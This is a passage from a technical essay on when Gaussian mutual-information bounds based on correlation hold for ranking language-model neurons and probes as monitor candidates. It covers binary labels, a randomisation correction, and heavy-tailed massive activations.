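The proof loses information in step 3 if the best predictor is a curve rather than a straight line. Stopping before that step gives a tighter bound. With ν for the share of the target's variance that the best possible predictor leaves unexplained,

I(U;Y) ≥ −½ log ν ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²).

Bowsher and Voliotis tested both bounds in simulations with 25 or 50 observations. In one of their models, a transformation made a variable with a two-peaked distribution Gaussian, and its relation to the other variable then followed an S-shaped curve. They estimated the curve with a smoothing spline and computed a bootstrap interval for each bound. The intervals based on correlation were well below those based on the curve.

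They then used the bounds to correct the nearest-neighbour estimator of Kraskov and colleagues, which gave values far too low for strong dependence in such small samples. Their combined estimate is the larger of the nearest-neighbour value and the lower end of the bootstrap interval. This reduced the error substantially with the curve-based interval, but the correlation-based interval was too low to help.

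A builder can therefore train a nonlinear probe, take its held-out correlation with a Gaussian target and put that into the formula. The bound is not guaranteed if the target is also transformed nonlinearly. Bowsher and Voliotis point out that the maximal correlation, the highest correlation that transforming both variables can reach, gives no lower bound because the transformed target need not be Gaussian. In Foster and Grassberger's example, both variables reveal which of two groups a case belongs to, so replacing each variable with the group label gives a maximal correlation of 1. The formula then gives infinity, although the group label has very little entropy.

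### Why covariance alone gives no bound

That example also shows that no lower bound can rest on covariance alone. Let ε be the share of cases that are independent draws around zero (1% in the earlier version) and σ their standard deviation, while all other cases equal 1 on both variables. The correlation is then

ρ = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + σ²),

which hardly depends on ε when ε is small. With σ = 0.1, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 leaves the correlation at 0.99 and the formula at 1.96 nats.

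The mutual information falls, however, because it equals the entropy of group membership,

−ε log ε − (1 − ε) log(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.001 this is 0.008 nats, so the formula's value is nearly 250 times too high. As ε shrinks further, the information goes to zero while the correlation stays the same. So for any correlation below 1, the greatest lower bound on the information is zero unless we also know something about the variables' distributions.

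The last row of the table is a smoothed version of this case. An exactly repeated value has no density, so the smoothed version replaces the value 1 with a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.001. Each variable is extremely non-Gaussian, with nearly all of its mass in a narrow spike and a few cases far away. The joint distribution is non-Gaussian for the same reason, but J(X,Y) is 1.908 nats less than J(X) + J(Y), which cancels nearly all of the 1.916 nats from the formula.

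The identity also explains why, at a given covariance, the joint Gaussian is a saddle point of the information rather than the minimum Kraskov and colleagues had taken it for. If X and Y keep Gaussian marginals (individual distributions) but their dependence changes, only J(X,Y) rises, and so does the information. If the marginals change too, J(X) + J(Y) can rise by more than J(X,Y), which lowers the information. Among distributions with that covariance, the Gaussian is thus the minimum only over those with Gaussian marginals.

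Foster and Grassberger considered such a case unlikely in real applications, except for outliers. In the running example, malformed prompts could be such outliers. In a sample of 2,000 problems, ε = 0.001 means two problems. Suppose the model solves all the others every time, and a certain neuron has the same value on all of them. The two remaining prompts are malformed, so the model fails on them and the neuron's activation drops to nearly zero. The neuron would have a correlation of about 0.99 with the success rate and rank near the top, although it can only detect malformed prompts. Neither a larger sample with the same rate of malformed prompts nor held-out testing would help, because the correlation is real.

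### Heavy tails that leave the bound intact

The formula can hold even when the data have outliers. The bivariate Student-t distribution is a standard model of heavy-tailed data. To sample from it, one draws a jointly Gaussian pair and divides both values by the same random factor. Its tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom, m, decrease. At m = 3, about one value in 300 is more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with fewer than one in a million for a Gaussian.

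Neither variable is Gaussian here, so the one-sided condition doesn't apply, but the information can be calculated directly. A single Student-t variable with unit scale has the differential entropy

h₁ = ((m + 1)/2) [ψ((m + 1)/2) − ψ(m/2)] + log[√m B(m/2, ½)],

where B is the beta function and ψ is again the digamma function. The pair has the entropy

h₂ = log 2π + ½ log(1 − ρ²) + (m + 2)/m.

The mutual information is 2h₁ − h₂, or

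I = −½ log(1 − ρ²) + c(m), with c(m) = 2h₁ − log 2π − (m + 2)/m.

The constant c(m) doesn't depend on the correlation. It is 0.042 nats at 3 degrees of freedom, 0.017 at 5 and 0.005 at 10, and it approaches zero as the distribution approaches a Gaussian. The formula is therefore always a little too low. The extra information comes from the shared random factor, which makes an extreme value of one variable more likely when the other is extreme, even if the correlation is zero.

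The Student-t pair and the two clusters both have extreme values, but in the Student-t pair the extreme cases follow the same linear relation as the ordinary ones. In the two clusters, there is no relation within either group, so the correlation comes entirely from the distance between them. Heavy tails therefore don't break the bound by themselves, although they make ρ harder to estimate from a sample.

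The formula also gives a valid lower bound for any pair obtained by applying an invertible function, such as the cube or the exponential, to each of two jointly Gaussian scalars separately. These transformations leave the mutual information unchanged. They can't increase the absolute value of the correlation, because the maximal correlation of jointly Gaussian variables equals the absolute value of their ordinary correlation, a fact that Asoodeh and colleagues also use.

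*Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* includes a numerical test on exponentials of Gaussian variables. The correlation is 0.9, which the formula converts to 0.83 nats, while the true mutual information is 0.85 nats. As the sample grew, the formula's estimate converged to the true value only when the authors first took logarithms or used ranks to make each variable Gaussian.

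In practice, it is hard to know whether a neuron and a success rate form such a pair. Painsky and Tishby (2017) call the assumption very restrictive in *Gaussian Lower Bound for the Information Bottleneck Limit*. The condition on the target is easier to check because it concerns only one variable.

### A valid bound can be zero

A valid lower bound can be far below the true mutual information. Let X be a standard normal variable and Y = X². Their covariance is the average of X³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel, so the formula gives a lower bound of zero nats. This bound is valid, as the theorem guarantees when X is Gaussian, but the mutual information is infinite because X completely determines the continuous variable Y.

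In a more realistic version of the example, Y is X² plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The mutual information is then finite but still at least 1.67 nats, and the correlation is still zero. Two variables can also each be normal without being jointly Gaussian. If Y equals X or −X with equal probability, X and Y are both standard normal and uncorrelated, but each determines the other's absolute value.

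Foster and Grassberger found hidden dependence of this kind in measurements of 12,600 genes under 336 conditions. They compared BCL6, a gene important in cancer, with all the others. Two had rank correlations with BCL6 below 0.1 in absolute value but an estimated mutual information above 0.3 nats. The plots suggested that the sample contained at least two distinct populations of cells. A sample of prompts could have a similar structure if it mixed several kinds of problem.

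A nonlinear probe solves this problem only in some cases. It can fail for the earlier neuron that responds to both the easiest and the hardest problems. If the success rates are symmetric around their mean, a strong activation is equally likely to come from a very high or a very low rate, so the best prediction at every activation is the mean. The nonlinear bound is then also zero, although the neuron distinguishes extreme problems from average ones. The builder would have to choose a different target, such as the distance of the success rate from its mean. A nonlinear probe works well for the reverse pattern, where problems are easiest at a medium activation, because the activation determines the success rate.

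If the target is Gaussian, a high score therefore shows that a candidate carries information, but a candidate with a low score may still carry information.

### What published statements assume

Papers that use the bound differ in what they require, and some wordings are broader than the proofs behind them.

Painsky and Tishby use the same two steps as above, but allow any transformations of X and Y in place of weighted sums. They require both transformed vectors to be Gaussian, each on its own, although it is enough for one of them to be. Their inequality is printed with the ratio of determinants upside down, which would make the bound negative. They also note that when both transformed scalars must be Gaussian, their correlation can't exceed the maximal correlation, so even the best transformations may miss some of the dependence.

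*Mutual Information of Neural Network Initialisations* (Tanner and Ughi, 2021) studies how much information about the input reaches each layer of an untrained network with random weights. It introduces the Gaussian expression as a lower bound for "a general distribution", but the proposition that follows requires one of the two variables to be Gaussian. Tanner and Ughi meet this condition by choosing Gaussian inputs. A trained language model's inputs are text, so the introductory sentence alone does not guarantee that the bound holds there.

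*Sifting Common Information from Many Variables* (2016) states the condition as a Gaussian marginal for each variable, citing Foster and Grassberger. That is enough for the mutual information between two scalars, but not between two vectors, because a weighted sum of normal variables need not be normal.

Two components on each side are enough for a counterexample. Let X₁ and Y₁ be standard normal. In 99.9% of cases they are independent, with X₂ = −X₁ and Y₂ = −Y₁. In the remaining 0.1% they have the same sign but independent magnitudes, with X₂ = X₁ and Y₂ = Y₁. All four variables are standard normal. The sums X₁ + X₂ and Y₁ + Y₂ are zero except in the rare cases, and their correlation, which is the first canonical correlation, is 0.64. The formula then gives 0.26 nats. The true mutual information is 0.009 nats, nearly all of it about whether a case is rare.

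For a target with several components, the builder must therefore check that the projected target bᵀY is Gaussian. Making each component Gaussian beforehand doesn't guarantee this. A scalar target doesn't have this problem, because its projection is the target itself.

In the most recent of these papers, *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026) score how strongly each input feature affects a model's output. They state the mutual information formula as an equality and correctly name joint Gaussianity as the condition. They then claim that their score increases with the squared canonical correlation, and therefore with mutual information, but this doesn't follow from their definition. The score's numerator contains only the difference between the two variables' means, so the score is zero when both means are zero, whatever the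 correlation.

Sengupta and colleagues also run experiments on data that are far from jointly Gaussian, including word frequencies in newsgroup posts and the pixels of small images. If the theorem applied, their score and mutual information would rank features in the same order, but the rank correlation they report between the two is −0.26. They attribute the disagreement to a difference in purpose, because their score measures dependence through the model's outputs and mutual information measures dependence in general. Whatever the cause, a theorem about Gaussian data can't justify treating that ranking as a ranking by mutual information.

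## Yes-or-no properties: why the formula overstates

Most properties a builder wants to monitor have yes-or-no labels, such as whether a request is malicious or a statement is true. A target with two values can't be Gaussian, so the theorem that needs only one Gaussian side guarantees a lower bound only if the projected activations are Gaussian. If the activations are Gaussian within each class, with equal covariance, the formula gives an upper bound on the mutual information.

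### Canonical correlation with a two-valued target

Let the label Y be 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones, and let p be the share of positives. For a single neuron, the score depends only on p and on D, the distance between its mean activations in the two classes in units of the within-class standard deviation. For a layer, let δ be the vector of differences between the class means and Σw the average covariance matrix within the classes, weighted by class size. Then

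D² = δᵀ Σw⁻¹ δ.

The score follows in three steps.

1. The covariance between the activations and the label is p(1 − p)δ, and the variance of the label is p(1 − p).
2. The total covariance of the activations is Σw + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, the spread within the classes plus the spread between their means. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the same decomposition for probes on language models.
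3. For a scalar target, ρ² = σxyᵀ Σx⁻¹ σxy / σy². Inserting the first two results and inverting the matrix gives

ρ² = p(1 − p)D² / (1 + p(1 − p)D²).

The best weights are proportional to Σw⁻¹δ, which is R. A. Fisher's linear discriminant (1936). They separate the class means as far as possible relative to the spread within the classes. *Designing various component analysis at will* (2012) notes that canonical correlation reduces to Fisher's method for any number of classes if each class has its own 0-or-1 indicator. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) points out that the numbers chosen for the labels don't affect the direction of the weights.

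The score depends on how common the positives are. A neuron with D = 2 has a correlation of 0.71 with the label if half of all requests are malicious, but 0.20 if 1% are. Conversely, *General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* converts a correlation of 0.25 to D = 0.52 for equal classes and D = 1.18 for a 95-to-5 split. Luck and Hutson (2020), in *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation*, treat this dependence as a source of irreproducible results. They support a standard adjustment that sets p to ½, which gives ρ = D / √(D² + 4).

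That adjustment makes sense for comparing the separation of two groups across studies, but not for measuring information, because a rare label has little entropy. If 1% of requests are malicious, the label's entropy is 0.056 nats. For a neuron with D = 4, the adjusted correlation is 0.89, which the Gaussian formula converts to 0.80 nats. A builder who collects equal numbers of malicious and harmless requests gets the same inflated figure without adjusting anything. Computing ρ with the shares of positives and negatives expected in use, and weighting the within-class covariances by those shares, corrects this.

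### From lower bound to upper bound

Inserting ρ² into the Gaussian formula gives

½ log(1 + p(1 − p)D²).

This expression is the capacity of a Gaussian channel, which adds independent normal noise to its numerical input. The capacity is the most information that an input of a given variance can convey. Here the label is the input, the variation within the classes is the noise, and p(1 − p)D² is the signal-to-noise ratio. Only a Gaussian input reaches the capacity, so a label with two values conveys less information than the formula gives.

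The proof assumes that the activations are Gaussian within each class and have the same covariance matrix in both.

1. Under these assumptions, the log ratio of the two class densities is a linear function of the activations, with weights Σw⁻¹δ. The projection U onto these weights therefore keeps all the information about the label, so I(X;Y) = I(U;Y).
2. Scale U so that its variance within each class is 1. Given the label, U is normal and has entropy ½ log(2πe).
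3. Without the label, U has variance 1 + p(1 − p)D². No distribution with this variance has more entropy than the Gaussian, so h(U) ≤ ½ log[2πe(1 + p(1 − p)D²)].
4. Subtracting the entropy in step 2 gives I(X;Y) ≤ ½ log(1 + p(1 − p)D²).

The formula is exact only if U is Gaussian overall. When D is above zero, U is a mixture of two normal distributions with different means, so the formula is too high by exactly J(U), the non-Gaussianity of the mixture.

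Numerical integration gives the true values in this table, in nats. The label's entropy is 0.693 for balanced classes and 0.056 for 1% positives.

| Share of positives | D | ρ | Gaussian formula | True information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.71 | 0.347 | 0.337 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.89 | 0.805 | 0.633 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.95 | 1.151 | 0.689 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
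| 1% | 4 | 0.37 | 0.074 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.51 | 0.152 | 0.055 |

The overstatement is negligible for weak candidates and large for strong ones. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, by Guo, Shamai and Verdú, shows that as the signal-to-noise ratio rises, information grows at a rate equal to half the mean squared error of the best estimate of the input, scaled to variance 1. When the noise dominates, this error is close to 1 whatever the input's distribution, so the information is about ½p(1 − p)D². With less noise, a two-valued input is easier to estimate than a Gaussian one, because the estimator only has to decide between two values. The information then levels off at the label's entropy, while the formula keeps rising. The formula passes the entropy at D = √12, about 3.5, for balanced classes and at almost the same distance for 1% positives.

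#### How realistic the assumption is

Ying and colleagues provide some evidence that the Gaussian assumption is reasonable for linear probes. They trained probes on 24 data sets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, using Llama-3.3-70B and two smaller models, and examined the distribution of the probes' outputs within each class. A Gaussian has zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis. Skewness was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases, and excess kurtosis was within ±1 in 79%. Most of the high kurtosis came from one data set about sycophantic lying. However, each output is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, each averaged over the tokens of a response, and both the summing and the averaging push a distribution towards the Gaussian. The activation of a single neuron at a single token may be distributed quite differently.

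For such outputs, the area under the ROC curve equals Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An area of 0.8 corresponds to D = 1.19 and, if the classes are balanced, to about 0.15 nats.

Ying and colleagues also report D for full layers, with values from 22 to 2,725. The formula would convert these to between 2.4 and 7.2 nats, although a balanced yes-or-no label has an entropy of only 0.69 nats and can't provide more information than that. They calculated the distances on the same examples they used to estimate the means and covariances, and many of the data sets have fewer examples than the layer has activations, so much of the distance is probably due to overfitting. Even with a perfectly estimated D, the formula gives more than the label's entropy whenever D is above 3.5.

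If the classes are not Gaussian, the formula can overstate or understate the information. Suppose a neuron's activations are spread evenly over an interval of length 1 in each class, and the two intervals are offset by half their length. With balanced classes, half of the activations lie outside the overlap and determine the label, while the rest give no information about it. The mutual information is therefore half of the label's 0.693 nats, or 0.347 nats, but the formula gives only 0.280. The builder can't tell from the correlation alone whether the formula's value is too high or too low.

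### When the overstatement matters

For a single label, all candidates share the same p, so ranking them by ρ, D or the formula gives the same order. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, ranking by the true information also gives that order, so the overstatement doesn't change the ranking.

In *Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2022) tested a ranking of this kind on RoBERTa, an older language model with 24 layers. For six classification tasks, they computed the canonical correlation between each layer's activations and the class labels, and separately trained a classifier on each layer. Across layers, the correlation between the canonical correlation and the classifier's performance on held-out data was between 0.93 and 0.99. The canonical correlation predicted performance better on every task than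 their own measure, the ratio of within-class to between-class variability, but required tuning a regularisation penalty. The classes were nearly balanced, so the result may not hold for rare properties.

The overstatement matters when the builder compares different targets. Suppose one neuron separates a balanced label with D = 4, and another has a correlation of 0.85 with a Gaussian target. The formula gives 0.805 nats for the first and 0.641 for the second. But the true value is 0.633 for the first and at least 0.641 for the second, so the second should rank higher. The overstatement also matters when a builder requires a minimum number of nats before deploying a monitor.

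### A correction that restores the lower bound

The label can't be Gaussian, but the builder can replace it with a Gaussian variable that carries the same information about the activations. *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors* (2019) notes that only randomisation can turn a discrete variable into a continuous uniform one, and the same is true for a Gaussian. Hughes (2021), in *On the Occasional Exactness of the Distributional Transform Approximation*, traces the technique back to at least the 1960s.

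Let z be the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Replace each positive label with a random draw from the part of the normal distribution below z, and each negative label with a draw from the part above it. Call the result Ỹ. It has three useful properties:

- Ỹ is exactly standard normal, because each part of the distribution receives its correct share of cases.
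- I(X;Ỹ) = I(X;Y). The draws depend on the activations only through the label, so they add no information, and anyone can recover the label by checking whether Ỹ is below z. *Information estimation using nonparametric copulas* (2018) proves the same result for whole numbers with random noise that fills the gaps between them.
- The correlation of Ỹ with any function of the activations is a fixed multiple of the label's correlation with that function.

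The multiple follows from the averages of Ỹ in the two classes. These are −φ(z)/p for positives and φ(z)/(1 − p) for negatives, where φ is the normal density, so they differ by φ(z)/(p(1 − p)). The covariance with the activations changes by this factor, apart from the sign. Dividing by the standard deviations, which are √(p(1 − p)) for the label and 1 for Ỹ, shows that the squared correlation changes from ρ² to cρ², with

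c = φ(z)² / (p(1 − p)).

Since Ỹ is Gaussian, the one-sided condition now holds, and

I(X;Y) ≥ −½ log(1 − cρ²).

This bound is valid for activations of any distribution with finite variance. The builder doesn't need to draw random numbers, because c depends only on p. The value of c is 2/π (about 0.64) for balanced labels, 0.34 when 10% of labels are positive, and 0.07 when 1% are.

The essay on copula modelling objects to randomisation because it creates an artificial continuous variable, and argues for analysing discrete data directly. That is a fair objection if the goal is to describe the shape of the dependence, but the bound uses only the amount of information, which randomisation leaves unchanged. The argument does fail, however, if we replace the random position within each label's share with its midpoint, as Hughes does to approximate likelihoods. This works well in some of his models,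 but here it would turn Ỹ back into a two-valued variable.

#### How loose the corrected bound is

The next table applies the correction to the earlier cases, again in nats. The column for a linear output uses ρ, and the last column uses the correlation between the label and its probability given the activations.

| Share of positives | D | True information | Corrected bound, linear output | Corrected bound, probability |
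|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.111 | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.337 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.633 | 0.356 | 0.449 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.689 | 0.425 | 0.503 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 4 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.037 |

With a linear output, the bound recovers 55% to 62% of the information when the labels are balanced, but only 7% to 17% when positives are rare. Even a perfect correlation would guarantee at most 0.506 of the 0.693 nats in a balanced label.

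For rare labels, much of the loss comes from using a linear output. At D = 4 with 1% positives, a linear output explains 14% of the label's variance, while the probability of a positive label explains 78% because it stays near zero for most requests and rises steeply for the few suspicious ones. The nonlinear bound of Bowsher and Voliotis allows this probability to replace the linear output because Ỹ is Gaussian. The builder can fit a logistic regression and use the held-out correlation between its predicted probabilities and the labels as ρ. If the result is still too loose, a bound based on the classifier's cross-entropy avoids the randomisation.

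The correction also works for the earlier example of two malformed prompts among 2,000 problems, where the success rate is effectively a label with p = 0.001. It lowers the formula's value from 1.96 nats to 0.006 nats, below the true value of 0.008 nats.

The formula needs only a small correction for a success rate with eleven possible values. The builder divides the normal distribution into eleven parts, each with the same probability as the matching success rate. The builder then replaces each success rate with the average of its part and computes ρ from these averages. The constant c is the variance of the eleven averages. If all eleven values are equally common, c is 0.96, so a correlation of 0.6 guarantees at least 0.21 nats of mutual information, compared with 0.22 for a Gaussian target.

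#### The biserial correlation

The factor √c also appears in the biserial correlation, a classical statistic for labels made by cutting a normal variable at a threshold, such as a pass mark on a test. Even if the activation is proportional to the test score, its correlation with the pass-or-fail label can't exceed √c. Luck and Hutson cite a maximum of 0.79, close to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the value of √c for an even split. The biserial correlation therefore divides ρ by √c to estimate the correlation with the underlying score.

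The corrected bound multiplies by √c instead, because it concerns the label alone. For a balanced label and ρ = 0.6, the corrected bound is 0.13 nats, while the uncorrected formula gives 0.22. Using the biserial correlation of 0.75 in the formula would give 0.42 nats, which estimates the information about the underlying score, if one exists and is jointly Gaussian with the activation. For a label such as whether a request is malicious, it is not obvious that a normally distributed score exists. The biserial correlation can also exceed 1 if the classes are far apart, as it does for a balanced label with D = 4, and the formula is then undefined.

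### Classes that differ only in variance

All these scores rise with D, which depends on the difference between the class means. If the means are equal, ρ, the formula's value and the corrected bound for a linear output are all zero, but the activations may still carry information about the label. Suppose a neuron's activations are normal with mean zero in both classes, but with standard deviation 1 on harmless requests and 3 on malicious ones. A large positive or negative activation is then evidence of a malicious request. With balanced classes, the neuron carries 0.19 nats about the label.

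Twenty such neurons, independent within each class, would let a suitable classifier identify malicious requests with an error rate of at most 0.3%. Their first canonical correlation with the label would still be zero, because every weighted sum of them has the same mean in both classes.

*Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis* (2025) proves that linear discriminants maximise the squared distances between classes when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. The guarantee doesn't extend to classes with different covariances, where the useful differences may be in squares and products of activations. Xie and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of their measure, giving the example of two classes that form concentric rings. They consider such patterns rare inside neural networks. The strong results of linear probes fit that view, but they come from properties that linear probes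 can detect, so they are weak evidence about properties that linear probes miss.

A builder who suspects that the classes differ in variance can add each activation's absolute value or square as another candidate. In the single-neuron example, the absolute value has different means in the two classes, with D = 1.18. Its correlation with the label is 0.51, and the corrected bound guarantees 0.09 of the 0.19 nats.

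## Heavy-tailed activations: what is measured and what it does to the score

Activations differ from a Gaussian mainly in having heavy tails, and language models have two main sources of extreme values. A few tokens have enormous activations that hardly depend on the text, and many neurons are nearly inactive on most tokens but strongly active on a few. The enormous activations distort the ranking most. They can move a useless candidate to the top when the target is extreme on the same tokens, and a good candidate to the bottom even when the target is Gaussian.

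### Which tokens have massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the output vectors of each layer in several models. The largest activation was 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median magnitude was 0.2, and 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, where the median was 0.3. They called an activation massive if its magnitude was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. A short sentence produced about 40,000 activations per layer in LLaMA2-7B, of which at most four were massive.

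These values always appear in the same few channels, where a channel is one position in the layer's vector, followed across tokens. LLaMA2-7B has two such channels, and from layer 2 to layer 30 of 32 their values are massive only on the first token of a text and on its first full stop or newline. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only on the first token, but Mixtral also has them on other delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of".

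Massive activations barely change from text to text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their means, the model's average accuracy on five tasks stayed at 68.9%. Setting them to zero lowered it to 36.8%. The model's accuracy therefore depends on these values being present, but not on how they vary between texts. A monitor can learn little from them except that a token is the first in its text.

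*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why these tokens become outliers. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, which turns its vector towards a particular direction. An early feed-forward block then squares the component along that direction and amplifies it. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so the same thing can happen to them. Which token comes first hardly matters. In Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model in the running example, 99.8% of the vocabulary became outliers when placed first.

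According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has its massive activations on the first full stop rather than the first token, unless the text starts with the special beginning-of-sequence token. Removing the first token from the sample can therefore leave the outliers in.

How much this affects a ranking depends on which tokens the builder reads:

- **Every token.** In a text of 4,096 tokens, the first token alone can give a channel of LLaMA2-7B about 10,000 times the variance of all its other values, assuming those have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is typical of the layer.
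- **The last token.** This avoids most of the outliers, but not always. Suppose every prompt ends with a newline. In LLaMA2-7B, that newline would be massive only if the problem contains no earlier full stop or newline. Such problems are probably short and may be easier, so the channel could correlate with the success rate for that reason alone.
- **The average over all tokens.** A first-token value of 2,557 adds 51 to the average of a 50-token prompt and 13 to that of a 200-token prompt. The channel then mostly measures prompt length. If long problems are harder, it will score well, but the builder could have counted the tokens instead.

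### What published kurtosis figures measure

The usual measure of heavy tails is excess kurtosis,

E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3,

which is zero for a Gaussian. Most measurements come from research on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits and loses precision when a few of them are very large. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, report an excess kurtosis of 1,819 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained in the standard way.

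Such a figure does not show that any particular candidate is heavy-tailed. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, computes kurtosis for whole tensors, which pool many channels. If a layer has 4,096 channels, each Gaussian across tokens with variance 1, and one has a mean of 100 while the others have a mean of zero, the pooled excess kurtosis is about 2,060. A constant offset does not affect the correlation, because the calculation subtracts the mean first.

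Some channels have large values on many tokens. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found channels in GPT2-Medium that were outliers at every position and most extreme at the first. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 frequently large channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these had massive activations. Quantisation has to handle both kinds of channel, but the score depends only on variation across examples, so the builder has to compute kurtosis separately for each candidate.

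The layers most affected also depend on what one measures. Massive activations in a layer's output appear early and disappear near the end. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Qwen3 8B they start in layer 7 of 36 and are removed in the last two layers. Dong and colleagues, who tracked smaller models during training, often found the largest magnitudes and the highest kurtosis in the last four layers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports outliers in the neurons inside a layer only for a few shallow and a few deep layers, again on first tokens and tokens with little meaning. This fits the mechanism, in which neurons in the early layers create the massive activations and neurons in the late layers cancel them. Of the 459,000 neurons in the running example, the builder should therefore check those in the earliest and latest layers first.

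### Models trained to avoid outliers

Massive activations are a consequence of design and training choices, and recent work has removed most of them with little or no loss in performance. Park and colleagues replaced the standard Adam optimiser with Muon, used a normalisation with one scale for all channels, and added a learned projection to the embeddings. Excess kurtosis fell from 1,819 to 0.04, while the average score on ten benchmarks barely changed, from 41.5 to 41.4. With Muon alone, excess kurtosis was still 1,575. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) also found only small differences in activation kurtosis between models optimised with Adam and with Muon.

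Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the setup at a time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Change to the model or its training | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for attention queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 |
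| A gate on each attention head, controlled by the current token | 186 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Models that predict text about equally well can thus differ by a factor of 400 in their largest activation. Other training recipes have similar effects. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) kept kurtosis orders of magnitude below that of a standard Llama model over 420 billion training tokens, though it computed kurtosis without subtracting the mean. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), a lower learning rate alone slowed the growth of kurtosis. A builder therefore can't assume that a new model has LLaMA2's outliers or that it lacks them.

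Removing massive activations may not remove every outlier. In most language models, the first token also receives a disproportionate share of attention (an attention sink). Park and colleagues still found attention sinks in their outlier-free model. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, gates on each head or channel suppressed both attention sinks and massive activations, but extra normalisation suppressed only the massive activations. A target based on attention can therefore have extreme values on first tokens even when the model's activations do not.

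### Neurons and features that are rarely active

Heavy tails can also come from activations that are informative because they are rare. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those sub-networks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

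Other models are less sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%. For the model Tigges and colleagues studied, inneratom-ai found a share of 12% after counting a sub-network that the earlier study had left untouched and ranking all neurons together. These experiments measure how much the model depends on strong activations, which is related to kurtosis but not the same.

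A neuron's extreme values can mean different things in different contexts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But the same neuron can add to the output in unrelated contexts at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. If the target is whether a request concerns hacking, religious texts would weaken this neuron's correlation with the target, but discarding its extreme values would also remove the values that help identify hacking requests.

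Sparse autoencoders are separate networks designed to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, most of which are zero on any given token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as these features. Being active only rarely is enough to give a feature high kurtosis. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 95 if its strength when active is constant, and about 600 if that strength follows an exponential distribution.

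This kind of heavy tail lowers the score relatively little. Suppose a feature is on for exactly the 1% of problems with the highest values of a Gaussian target. Its mutual information with the target is 0.056 nats, the entropy of its on/off state. Its correlation with the target is 0.27, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.037 nats, two thirds of the true value.

### A useless candidate at the top

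Suppose a builder wants to monitor which tokens a model relies on and uses the total attention each token receives from one head as the target. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each token distributes a total attention weight of 1, so the average token receives 1. If the first token receives a tenth of all attention, its total is 100.

As a simplified model, let the candidate signal and the target be independent normal variables with variance 1, except on the first token of each text. There, the signal is higher by 1,000 and the target by 100. This affects 0.1% of tokens, so

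- the variance of the signal is 1 + 0.001 × 0.999 × 1,000² = 1,000,
- the variance of the target is 1 + 0.001 × 0.999 × 100² = 10.99,
- the covariance is 0.001 × 0.999 × 1,000 × 100 = 99.9.

The correlation is 99.9 / √(1,000 × 10.99) = 0.95, which the Gaussian formula converts to 1.19 nats. But the signal and target are independent once we know whether a token is the first one, so their mutual information can't exceed the entropy of that yes-or-no variable, which is 0.008 nats. The formula's value is about 150 times this limit.

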